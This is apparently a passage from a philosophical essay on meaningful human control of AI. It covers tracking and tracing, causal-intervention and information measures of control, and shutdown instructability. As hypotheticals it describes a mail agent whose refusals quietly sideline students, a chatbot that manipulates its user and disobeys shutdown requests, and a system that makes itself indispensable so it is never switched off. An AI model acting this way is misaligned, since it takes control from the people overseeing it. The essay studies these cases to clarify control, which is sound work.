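A system can meet either half of this double requirement without the other. It could have perfect figures on every bridge and waiting list but apply a formula that no council member could influence. Or it could follow the members' reasons but rely on waiting lists from the wrong town. In both cases the money may go to the right place, but not because the system tracks everything it should.

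Their best-known illustration is an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies and labels new pictures correctly. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to label animals correctly in a wide variety of possible situations where the animal is a wolf, on snow or on grass, and in an equally wide variety where it is not.

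The same thing could happen with the surplus. Suppose the system finds dangerous roads by counting complaints, and this year the most dangerous road also produced the most complaints. The money goes to the right road, but the system would have missed the worst road if it had been on an estate where hardly anyone writes to the council. A record of good results is weak evidence of tracking unless it includes cases where the property that matters and whatever usually accompanies it don't occur together. Tracking need not be perfectly reliable, however, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave designers to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

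### Tracing: someone who understands and can answer

Their other condition, tracing, starts from the familiar idea that someone can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when the accident happens, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. With machines, responsibility may trace back to several people instead of one.

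Modern airliners, for instance, carry systems that swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot who finds that he cannot do what he ought to do from the cockpit may be at fault for not checking it, or having it checked, before the flight. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult for the system's users.

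The condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who is in a position to understand both

(a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and

(b) that other people may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the firm's engineers know that the system uses no clinic figures from after June, but assume that the council will allow for this. The council members accept that they will have to answer to voters, but think the figures are current. The engineers then meet only (a), and the members only (b). The council may still pass the simple test, since it might get any of the four uses funded just by asking. Tracing therefore adds a requirement that no conditional about the council's wishes contains.

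Tracing is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition. Part (b) corresponds to the part of ownership that Fischer was willing to drop after Mele's example of Phil, who no longer thinks that he deserves praise or blame. The case for keeping it is stronger for machines. Phil's opinions about blame do not reduce his control over his own conduct, but someone in an organisation who thinks that the system's mistakes are another department's problem is less likely to look for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not merely to identify someone to blame afterwards.

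This is why they think Roorda asks too little. They quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to judge before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can obey humanitarian law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure that requires a general to know all this does not ensure that the general will.

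### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have many reasons for a single act, and the tracking condition does not specify which of them count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering them by their distance from the act. In their example, which Veluwenkamp (2022) discusses, a self-driving car is about to steer right, which could suit the driver because she intends to leave the motorway, is going home, wants an early night, or hopes to do well at work the next day. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and close in time to the movement. Distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, are more general and usually further from it in time.

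Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to the dual-mode car, which either drives itself or lets a person drive. Such a car might respond to traffic by slowing down, merging and giving way at all the right moments, but not respond to the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

Distal reasons matter more when a system takes thousands of small steps without supervision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. Over a week it declines a number of meetings, and each refusal is justified because the slot is taken, the person is unfamiliar or the topic is peripheral. But the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled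 the diary. The group leader considers mentoring one of her most important commitments and would be dismayed if she saw the pattern.

The example shows how a counterfactual test can give different results for the single act and for the pattern. For each refusal, it may be true that

the slot is free and the topic is central > the agent accepts the meeting.

But it is false that

mentoring matters less to her > students get less of her time,

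since the agent would have sent exactly the same replies if she had cared nothing for her students. Approving every message herself would not necessarily help, because she might have approved each refusal for the reason the agent gave. The council could have the same trouble with its surplus. Ten annual awards might each be defensible, although in ten years nothing has gone to the poorest district and every member thinks that district should come first.

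Baum and colleagues conclude that people must exercise part of their control before the agent acts. They call this anticipatory oversight. The principal writes a "normative agenda" that covers the purposes of the delegation, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a matter, and when it must hand a matter back. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the principal reviews what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. For this to count as tracking, the agent's behaviour has to change when the agenda changes, so an agenda that the software cannot follow gives the principal no control.

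One might object that a monthly count of refusals, sorted by type of correspondent, would have exposed the problem more simply. Baum and colleagues say that such reviews are too coarse and come after the harm. The count would come too late for that month's students. The group leader would also have to know in advance to count students separately, which is more likely if she has already written down that mentoring matters to her. Baum and colleagues describe the secretary's failure as a possibility, not something they observed. They also accept that no agenda will be complete, so the method works only as well as the inspections that reveal what the principal forgot to write.

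### Reasons or preferences?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's examples of reasons include intentions, plans, values and norms. Veluwenkamp objects that these are not, strictly speaking, reasons, and that designers need to know which kind of thing their system should follow. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason. Normative reasons are facts that count in favour of an act, so if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. People can also know the facts but fail to see what they count in favour of. Both kinds of reason occur at every distance from the act, so "proximal" does not mean "motivating" and "distal" does not mean "normative".

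Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the idea of meaningful human control gets its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, and those theories are about the capacity to act for good reasons. A drug addict who takes a drug because she craves it and believes it will satisfy the craving is responding to her motivating reasons. We still doubt her control, because she cannot respond to the reasons she has to stop.

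Veluwenkamp is right about the addict, but his conclusion about machines does not quite follow. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the addict's own thinking must be able to respond to good reasons. Once a machine counts as part of the mechanism, it can supply all of the response. For example, a locked cabinet might release the drug only when taking it was best for the addict. The addict and the cabinet together would respond very well to her normative reasons, but she would have no more control over her craving than before. Veluwenkamp's argument shows that good reasons must be able to influence the result, but it leaves open whether they must do so through anybody's judgement.

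Let N(x) mean "the balance of normative reasons favours x". For the council, the test of preferences requires P(x) > F(x) for all four uses, and the test of reasons requires N(x) > F(x). If the members want parks only because they have not read the report on the failed bridge, the system passes the test of preferences only if it funds parks, and the test of reasons only if it funds roads. No system can pass both unless the council wants what it has most reason to want.

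One argument for using preferences is that the council can settle what it prefers by voting, whereas someone has to judge what the normative reasons are. If the system makes that judgement by itself, the members' disagreement changes nothing, so they have lost control even if the system judges wisely. Sen's example of the unconscious patient also supports using preferences, because the doctors respected the patient's liberty by putting the patient's preference above their own medical judgement.

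The argument for using reasons instead of preferences is that preferences can rest on mistakes. It seems odd to say that the council controls the surplus if it would have chosen roads had it known about the bridge. Preferences also give little guidance when circumstances change. If the land for a new clinic turns out to flood every winter, the system cannot infer from a ranking with clinics at the top whether to hire nurses or build a school. It can infer this if it knows that the council chose clinics because of long waiting lists. Reasons are therefore especially useful in delegation, where nobody can foresee every circumstance.

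The double requirement of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests a way to keep the advantages of both. They say that a change in the facts may change a person's reasons, and that the system must then adapt to the new reasons. On this reading, a system that learns about the bridge must first tell the council and then follow its decision, even if the members read the report and still want parks. The facts affect the outcome through the council's judgement, so the members no longer get a result they didn't want because they hadn't read the report, but they can still decide badly. This is closer to what most people would mean by control than a system that learns about the bridge and changes the payment without asking the council. It is slower, however, and an autonomous weapon or a braking car often has no time to tell anyone.

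### Whose reasons?

The reply that the system should follow the council's own reasons assumes that reasons have owners. Veluwenkamp thinks that many may not. A reason is agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it. If I ought to visit a woman because she is my mother, you do not share my reason. It is agent-neutral if it does not refer to anyone in particular. If I ought to visit her because a visit would create a certain amount of happiness, then anyone who could create as much happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are of this neutral kind. From this distinction he builds an argument with three premises:

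1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

It follows that the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. He supports the first premise with the example of a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If the weapon kills somebody unjustly, this admirable aim does not help us identify who is responsible. The third premise is the important one. If a dangerous bridge is a reason for everybody to repair it, a system that responds to the danger tracks the reasons of the council, the ministry and the software firm alike, so its behaviour does not show that any one of them controls it.

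The second premise is the weakest as a reading of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who relied mainly on tracing to find the people responsible. It fits later writers better, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who is in control. Veluwenkamp himself thinks giving up this premise is the most plausible option. Tracking would then ensure that the system responds to the right reasons, whoever has them, and tracing alone would identify who is in control and responsible. Another option is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would be hard to accept for the many people who are consequentialists of some kind. His third option is to track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone but lack the support of theories of responsibility.

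His preferred solution also has a drawback. Tracing, as originally defined, requires a person involved with the system who understands it and knows that others may blame them. A technician who operates the council's system could meet both conditions while having no influence over which use gets the money. Used without tracking, tracing can identify somebody who is answerable for a result but did not control it.

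Baum and colleagues try to restore the link between reasons and people through roles. The group leader should make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and keep manuscripts confidential because her institution requires it. Even if such duties ultimately serve purposes that everyone shares, she has them because of her positions, and the agenda includes them as her duties. A system that follows the agenda therefore follows her reasons in particular. She must also answer for what the system does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues accept that this argument saves the framework only where there is a principal with a definite role.

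The reply works well for supervisors and students, but less well when several people's roles give them the same reason. The council has to care about the bridge because it governs the town, the regional ministry because it is in charge of transport, and the inspector because inspecting bridges is the job. A payment that responds to the bridge therefore tracks a role-based reason that all three share.

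A deeper difficulty is that a reason can be mine without my having any power over the system that follows it. A university could install an assistant that enforced the group leader's duties as a supervisor, filled her diary with students and ignored her objections. It would track reasons that apply to her because of her role, but it would control her. The assistant that Baum and colleagues describe avoids this fault only because she writes the agenda, inspects the results and can change the terms. She controls it because it would have acted differently if she had written a different agenda. This counterfactual about her choices would identify her as the controller even if every reason in the agenda were agent-neutral.

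The same point answers Veluwenkamp's puzzle about the bridge. The council and the ministry have the same reason to repair it, but they may disagree about whether clinics are more urgent. To find out who is in control, we ask whose judgement would have determined the payment if they had disagreed.

### A chip against weakness of will

Applying guidance control to machines assumes that a device can supply part of the responsiveness to reasons without taking the act away from the person. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) casts doubt on this assumption with a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. In Ovenden's case, a person acts intentionally through a process that responds suitably to reasons and for which the person has taken responsibility, but intuitively the person does not guide the act. If this intuition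 is right, taking responsibility for a moderately responsive mechanism is not enough for guidance control.

Ruth's case shows the force of the objection. She thinks that roads should come first but cannot bring herself to break her promise to vote for clinics. Suppose she has a chip of this sort fitted, which detects what she judges best and makes her vote for it whenever her nerve would fail. She knows how it works, chose it freely and accepts the blame for whatever it makes her do. Her voting is now more responsive to reasons. But when she is about to vote for clinics and her hand goes up for roads, it is natural to say that the chip steered her vote.

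One reply is that Ruth guided the vote by having the chip fitted, much as the drunk driver's accident traces back to her drinking. This explains why Ruth is responsible, but it does not show that she guided the vote that evening, any more than the driver guided the car into the wall. Another reply is to reject Ovenden's explicit assumption that having guidance control means actually guiding some action. If "guidance control" is only a name for whatever control responsibility requires, Ruth can have it even though the chip guides the vote. Anyone who gives this reply can no longer rely on the picture of a driver at the wheel, which gave the term much of its appeal.

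Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept much of this. They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a case that meets both without control would not refute them. They also don't require people to guide each act, since they hold that a commander can control an attack that a machine carries out hours later. But the chip does raise a question about treating the machine as part of the mechanism, because when a mixed process responds to reasons, we still have to find out which part is responding. The chip at least acts on Ruth's own judgement about how to vote. An AI system that made better judgements than the council members and acted on those instead would leave them with even less to do, though the process as a whole might respond to reasons better than any council ever has.

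### Any human in the chain

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge another gap in their definition, which requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. By their account, a system that does not follow its operator can still be under meaningful human control, as long as it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain from design to use, such as a designer, programmer or legislator.

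This is surely right for self-driving cars, which ought to obey the public authorities' traffic laws and not their drivers' personal interpretations of them. It also lets them describe deliberate wrongdoing correctly. In one of their cases, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her bad reasons and to the battlefield features she cares about, and she understands what it does. She is in control, which is why she is guilty. Nobody should expect a test of control to detect bad aims, since control does not guarantee good conduct.

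The same permissiveness causes a problem in the council example. The system that ignores the members divides the surplus by a national formula, which officials in the capital wrote for their own reasons. If those reasons had been different, the payments would have been too. One of the officials understands the software thoroughly and accepts that the public may blame her for the results. People in the chain therefore satisfy both tracking and tracing, so the payment can count as being under meaningful human control, even though nothing the seven council members wanted would have changed it.

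Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would answer that the definition refers to the relevant people, and that for a town's budget these are the councillors. That is reasonable, but it depends on whose reasons count as relevant. They acknowledge that this is a normative question, on which people can disagree while accepting the rest of the theory. The official may sincerely believe that national fairness matters more than what seven local politicians want, and neither tracking nor tracing can show that she is wrong.

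A claim that an AI-mediated decision is under human control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans. The simple test is cruder than the two conditions in most respects, but it has the advantage of requiring this information, because nobody can write down P(x) without stating whose preferences P describes. A council that buys a system with a certificate of meaningful human control should ask who would have to change their mind for the money to go somewhere else.

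## How much the outcome must vary, and in which direction

A precise version of the simple test has to specify both what changes and what counts as a suitable response. A council might ask who would have to change their mind for the money to go elsewhere. Its members might want roads for no new reason, or because a bridge had collapsed. The system might respond by funding roads, or merely by funding something other than clinics.

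### Changing the preference and nothing else

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models that give such a change an exact meaning. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) presents a version with background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and equations that determine every other variable. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the background values and all the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x).

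Let P now stand for the use that the council prefers and F for the use that gets the money. The simple test becomes

F = x under do(P = x), for x = roads, clinics, schools, parks.

Pearl's method evaluates such a statement about a past payment in three steps. We first infer the background values, such as the state of the bridges and the figures in the system's files, from what actually happened. We then replace the equation that produced the council's preference with "P = roads", and finally we recalculate everything that depends on P. Whatever came before the preference stays the same, so the waiting lists that made the members want clinics are just as long, even though the members want roads.

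The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on the same idea. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* describes his ideal intervention as a change in one variable that produces no change in any other variable at that time. Suppose a newspaper campaign persuades the council to want roads, and the system, which also reads the newspaper, funds roads. The campaign is not an ideal intervention on the council's preference, because it could have influenced the system directly. To find out whether the preference made the difference, we have to imagine the members changing their minds while the newspaper's coverage stays the same.

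Nobody has to be able to bring this about. Menzies and Price based a theory of causation on what free agents can do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons to think free action is an inadequate basis and turns to interventions instead.

The result also depends on which variable we set. The members' preference leads to a vote, the vote leads to an instruction, and the system receives the instruction. If we set the instruction to "roads" and roads get the money, we have shown that the system follows the instruction, but not that members who wanted roads would have given it. The seven members who sign whatever the system proposes would pass a test that changed their instruction but fail one that changed their preference.

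### Imagining a different history

The alternative is to keep all the equations unchanged and suppose that the background was different, so that the council came to prefer roads through the usual causes. Philosophers call this backtracking because it traces the change back to its causes.

Suppose the council wants roads if the bridge fails its inspection and clinics if it passes. The system ignores the council but applies the same rule to the inspection reports. This year the bridge passes, the council wants clinics, and clinics get the money. If we intervene to change only the council's preference, do(P = roads), the bridge still passes and the system still funds clinics, so the council fails the test. If we backtrack instead, the council would have wanted roads only if the bridge had failed, in which case the system would have funded roads. The council now appears to pass the test, although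 the system responds only to the inspection result.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows the same effect in a standard puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. Suppose that in the closest situation where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't throw either. The bottle survives in that situation, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

Backtracking also leaves more to decide. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model with three equations:

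X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃.

Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values U₁, U₂ and U₃ must be 1, 1 and −1. If an intervention had set Y to 3, X would have stayed at 1 and Z would have been 3. With backtracking, the value of Z when Y is 3 depends on what made Y larger. Z is 3 if only U₂ changed, 4 if X rose to 2, and 3.5 if X and U₂ each accounted for half of the increase.

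Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking and interventional counterfactuals suit different tasks, and they quote Woodward's view that backtracking is useful for diagnosis, when we want to know how the past would have had to differ. They also cite psychological experiments in which people switched between the two readings depending on context. A councillor who answers "yes" to "Would roads have got the money if you had wanted them?" may therefore be thinking of a year in which the bridge failed. The interventional reading is better for a test of control, because control requires the preference itself to make a difference.

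The choice between the readings is separate from the choice of date. The members bought the clinics-only system in the spring, so we could intervene on what they wanted then and follow the consequences forward to a different purchase. But we should not suppose that they want roads this morning and infer that they must have bought a different system.

### Four systems

Suppose the council is equally likely to want any of the four uses, and consider four systems. The complying system funds whatever the council wants. The pairing system groups roads with clinics and schools with parks, and always funds the same member of whichever pair includes the use the council wants. The scrambling system funds a different use for each preference, but never the one the council wants. The fixed system always funds clinics. The middle columns show what each system funds when the council wants the use at the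 top.

| System | Roads | Clinics | Schools | Parks | Information | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | roads | clinics | schools | parks | 2 bits | 100% |
| Pairing | roads | roads | schools | schools | 1 bit | 50% |
| Scrambling | clinics | schools | parks | roads | 2 bits | 0% |
| Fixed | clinics | clinics | clinics | clinics | 0 bits | 25% |

The match is the share of the four preferences for which the council gets what it wants. The information is the mutual information between the preference, set by intervention, and the outcome:

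I = H(F) − H(F | do(P)).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and an even chance between two outcomes gives one bit. H(F) is the uncertainty about where the money will go before anyone sets the preference, and H(F | do(P)) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. All four systems are deterministic, so the second term is zero. With the complying system, all four uses are equally likely to get the money, so H(F) is two bits. The scrambling system has the same spread of outcomes and therefore the same score. The pairing system pays for roads half the time and schools the other half, so it scores one bit. The fixed system scores zero because its outcome was never uncertain.

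Information measures how sensitive the outcome is to what the council wants, whereas the match measures how often the council is satisfied. The scrambling system is as sensitive as possible but never satisfies the council. The fixed system is completely insensitive but has a higher match, and it fully satisfies the council in any year when the council wants clinics. The two measures still constrain each other. A system that scores zero bits treats every preference alike, so with four equally likely preferences its match must be 25%. A match of 100% requires the full 2 bits, because the system must distinguish all four preferences, but a system can score 2 bits and have a match of 0%.

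Woodward's criterion for causation is much weaker than the simple test. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* states that, under this criterion, one variable causes another if at least one ideal intervention on the first changes the second. The council's preference therefore causes the payment under every system except the fixed one, but only the complying system passes the simple test. So changing the outcome is not enough for control if the change can go in any direction.

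Sensitivity is still worth measuring separately, because it limits what the members could achieve if they understood the system. Suppose the scrambling system reads a request form. Once the members know its pattern, they can ask for parks to get roads and for roads to get clinics, and their match rises from 0% to 100%. Understanding the pairing system would get them to 50% at most, because no request produces clinics or parks, and with the fixed system they would stay at 25%. But if the scrambling system used the members' emails to infer what they really wanted, they could not exploit its pattern by asking for something else.

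The match also has a weakness, because it treats every wrong option alike. A system that always funded the council's second choice would score 0%, the same as one that always funded its last choice. If the members' rankings are available, we can give three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. The first system then averages two points and the second none, even if both produce four different outcomes for the four preferences.

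### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology developed most of these concepts while asking whether DNA has a special role among the many causes that a cell needs to make RNA. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) reviews the debate. Kenneth Waters argues that many different changes in a DNA sequence would produce many different changes in the RNA, whereas changes in the enzyme RNA polymerase would mostly slow or stop RNA production. He therefore calls DNA a specific cause, but not RNA polymerase, although the cell needs both.

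Woodward illustrates the difference with a radio. The on/off switch affects whether we hear a station at all, and the tuning dial affects which one we hear. *Expanding the causal menu* uses a gas stove, whose knob can have just two positions or turn through many angles to give many sizes of flame. On Woodward's account, a cause is more specific the closer its states are to matching the states of the effect one to one. By this definition, the council's preference is an equally specific cause in the complying and scrambling systems, because the definition doesn't require the one-to-one pattern to be one that anyone wants.

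A veto is a switch in Woodward's sense. Suppose the system proposes clinics, the council blocks the payment unless it wants clinics, and a blocked surplus lapses. Clinics then get the money with probability 1/4 and it lapses with probability 3/4, which gives 0.81 bits and a match of 25%. The fixed system has the same match, but with a veto the council can at least prevent a payment it does not want. If a veto instead obliges the system to propose a use it has not yet proposed, the council can get any of the four uses after at most three vetoes, which take forty-two days if each proposal stands for a fortnight.

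*Measuring Causal Specificity* (2022), by Paul Griffiths and colleagues, turned the idea into the measure that the table uses, the mutual information between interventions on a cause and its effect. According to *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced the same quantity earlier under the name "effective information". It equals

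log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy),

where n is the number of states, four in the council's case. Determinism is high when each preference reliably leads to one outcome, and degeneracy is high when several preferences lead to the same outcome. The fixed system has a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 1. A system that drew one of the four uses from a hat would have a determinism of 0 and a degeneracy of 0. Both score zero bits, but the council would complain of stubbornness in one case and of caprice in the other.

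The definition needs interventions. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) points out that ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whether we learn about the outcome from the preference or the reverse. In the earlier example, the system ignores the council but reads the bridge reports. If the bridge failed in half of the past years, the records contain one bit of mutual information between what the council wanted and what got the money. When we set the preference by intervention, the mutual information is zero. A council that judges its control from old minutes and payment records could mistake this correlation for control.

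Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, distinguishes specificity from stability, which is whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. A system that follows the council's preference precisely in ordinary years, but reverts to a national formula whenever tax receipts fall, gives the council specific but unstable control. The four conditionals do not reveal the instability when receipts are normal, because changing the council's preference does not change the receipts.

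### Which preferences, and how probable?

The figures in the table assume that all four preferences are equally likely. Some such assumption is unavoidable because specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause, as *Measuring Causal Specificity* shows.

The choice of distribution can change the result a great deal. Suppose the council wants clinics with a probability of 97% and each of the other uses with a probability of 1%. The complying system's score then falls from 2 bits to 0.24, although the same software still funds whatever the council wants. The fixed system's match rises from 25% to 97%. A council would seem to lose most of its control just by having firm views, and a system that ignores the council would look almost perfect.

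Equal probabilities avoid this and fit the question better. We want to know how the members' preferences could affect the outcome, and for that purpose a preference they rarely have is as informative as one they have every year. We would use the actual probabilities instead to work out how often the members should expect to be disappointed.

Even if every option is equally probable, the result depends on how we divide the options. A system that responds only to preferences about roads handles one of the four options correctly. If we replace "roads" with twenty named roads, the same system handles twenty of twenty-three correctly. The division should therefore follow the distinctions that matter to the members, and whoever runs the test should settle it before seeing how the system behaves. They should choose how finely to distinguish outcomes in the same way. A system that funds "clinics"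 when the council wants clinics passes if the test distinguishes only the four uses, but it may spend the money on a new car park when the members wanted nurses.

How far the preferences should range is also an open question. David Lewis's definition of influence, which Ferreira Ruiz quotes, covers a substantial range of "not too distant" alterations of the cause. For a town council, that range presumably includes wanting to spend the surplus on parks and excludes wanting to spend it on a private army. A system could refuse to fund the army without reducing the council's control over its ordinary budget. But someone has to decide which preferences count, and if the designers exclude every preference that the system would not satisfy, any system will pass.

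### Random outputs

Many AI systems can give different answers to the same input. The strict conditionals are then too demanding, because it may be neither certain that roads would have got the money nor certain that they would not. We can use a probability instead and require that

Pr(F = x | do(P = x)) ≥ t, for x = roads, clinics, schools, parks,

where t is some threshold that suits the stakes. Take a system that funds the council's preferred use 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It passes at a threshold of 0.6 and fails at 0.9. With equally likely preferences its match is 70%, but it transmits only 0.64 of the 2 bits, because so much uncertainty about the outcome remains when the preference is known.

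A high probability that the council gets what it wants proves little about its control, because the fixed system is certain to fund clinics whether or not the council wants them. A useful check is therefore how much more likely an option becomes when the council wants it. Under the system that is right 70% of the time, the probability that roads get the money rises from 10% to 70% when the council wants roads, whereas under the fixed system the probability that clinics get it does not rise when the council wants clinics.

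Averages also don't always show what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the only options are roads and clinics, and two systems each toss a fair coin. The first funds roads on heads and clinics on tails, whatever the council wants. The second funds what the council wants on heads and the other option on tails. Under both systems, roads and clinics each have a 50% chance of being funded, whichever the council prefers, so the mutual information between preference and outcome is zero. But under the second system, every payment would have gone to the other option if the council's preference had been reversed and the coin had landed the same way.

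No series of trials could distinguish the two systems unless someone recorded the coin. Pearl's framework distinguishes them because it assigns a probability to the combination of what happened and what would have happened under a different preference. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some critics call statements about such combinations unscientific because nobody can measure both parts at once. We can assess control without settling that dispute. The second system makes the outcome depend on the council every time, but the members cannot use this dependence because they do not know its direction in advance. For random systems, the probabilities of satisfaction are therefore more relevant to control than whether the outcome depends on the council in an individual case.

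### Comparing life with and without the system

All of these measures compare different preferences with one another. Another approach takes each preference in turn and compares what happens with the AI system to what would happen without it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take this idea from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who called it non-obstruction. Let S be a set of goals that people might have. For Turner, an AI system is non-obstructive with respect to S if

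V(g | on) ≥ V(g | off), for every goal g in S.

V(g | on) is how well people would do by the standard of goal g if they had that goal, pursued it with their actual abilities, and had switched the system on. V(g | off) is the same quantity with the system off. People need not have all these goals. Turner argues that we do not know exactly what we want and may change our minds, so a system that serves only one version of our goals is dangerous even if it serves that version very well.

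Suppose that without any system, the council gets its preferred use funded 60% of the time, and otherwise the surplus lapses after a quarrel. The complying system raises the chance to 100% for all four preferences, so it obstructs none. The system that is right 70% of the time also obstructs none, despite its low score in bits. The pairing system helps a council that wants roads or schools and obstructs one that wants clinics or parks. The fixed system obstructs three of the four preferences, and the scrambling system obstructs all four.

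These results depend on comparing the system with what came before it. If a regional ministry had always spent the town's surplus on clinics, the fixed system would obstruct nobody, because it would take no control away. The council would still have no more control than it had under the ministry. Non-obstruction therefore measures how an AI system changes people's control, which a council needs to know when deciding whether to install one. The simple test measures how much control people have, so it suits a council that wants to know whether it is still in charge.

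Joe Collman objected to the comparison on other grounds. He argued that without a given AI system, people will probably not carry on as before. They may build another powerful system and mistakenly aim it at a narrow goal. People would then do extremely well by that goal and badly by nearly every other. A non-obstructive system would have to preserve this extreme result, because it must not make any goal in S even slightly harder to achieve, even if doing so would make the others much easier. It might even have to withhold a warning about the mistake, since people who heeded the warning would do a little worse by the narrow goal.

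A hasty council has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose that, left alone, the members would sign an irrevocable roads contract in March, before finding out in June what they really want. They would get 100% of what they could hope for if they turned out to want roads, and 20% if they wanted anything else. A system that persuaded them to wait would give them 99% if they wanted roads and 90% otherwise. The definition rules this system out because it would leave a council that wants roads one percentage point worse off.

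Turner disputed that the results would be so uneven by default, but he accepted that the strict condition could cause this problem and suggested a small margin. If a system only has to preserve, say, 98% of what people could have achieved for each goal, the advice to wait is acceptable. Collman agreed that a margin would deal with the likely cases, though he did not know how to choose the right size for a given set of goals. Turner also said that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want AI systems they can correct, not as a rule for an AI system to follow. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it gives little help in deciding whether a real system passes.

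Collman also worried about human competence. If we calculate V as though people pursued each goal skilfully, a system can satisfy the condition by offering them opportunities that only skilled people could use. A council given a brilliant but complicated investment plan might misread it and lose the whole surplus. Turner's definition refers to what people would actually do, which is the right standard, but nobody can observe how seven councillors would pursue a goal they do not have.

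### Being able to stop it

Carey and Everitt study a narrower kind of control, whether people can shut an AI system down. Their model contains a chain of events. The system acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the system responds, it does or does not actually stop, and the human ends up better or worse off. H = 0 stands for a request to shut down, S = 0 for the shutdown itself, and U for how well things turn out for the human, with 0 as a neutral result. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

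- Obedience: Pr(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system stops, along with any other systems it has set to work.
- Vigilance: the system leaves the human in a position to request shutdown whenever, on the human's information, stopping has a better expected result than continuing, and the human does so.
- Caution: the expected value of U if the system stops is at least 0.

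On average, such a system therefore leaves the human no worse off than neutral. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies. The expected result is then at least as good as always stopping, which caution ensures is not harmful.

The council's control consists of obedience, which connects the instruction to the outcome, and vigilance, which connects what is good for the members to the instruction. The intervention in the obedience condition matters because people may never issue the instruction. A system that would ignore a shutdown request disobeys nobody if no request arrives. Carey and Everitt call a system "weakly" instructable if it obeys only the requests that actually occur.

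Caution rules out another way for a system to avoid shutdown. Suppose the council's budget system also runs the payroll, and switching it off would leave the town's nurses unpaid. The members may reasonably never switch it off, however badly it spends the surplus. The system is obedient and the members are vigilant, but it still avoids shutdown because it has made itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests. Because it has also worked out what the user really values, the two distortions cancel out and it shuts down exactly when it should. They call such a system "shutdown aligned". The chatbot satisfies the user's present values but does not give the user control. If the user came to value simply being obeyed, the same behaviour would produce an expected result of −1, compared with 0 if the system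 shut down.

Their version of non-obstruction makes this precise. They change the human's values and resulting behavior, and require the system to do at least as well as shutting down after every such change. They prove that a system meets this requirement if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance, provided the changes do not make the human less vigilant. This proviso matters because members who stopped caring about clinics might also stop reading the clinic reports. Because the system is compared only with shutdown, an indispensable system can also pass, so caution has to be a separate condition.

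The main practical difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write this down could build a system to pursue it, and would need instructions much less. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. However, they expect some existing methods to fall short of the strict requirement.

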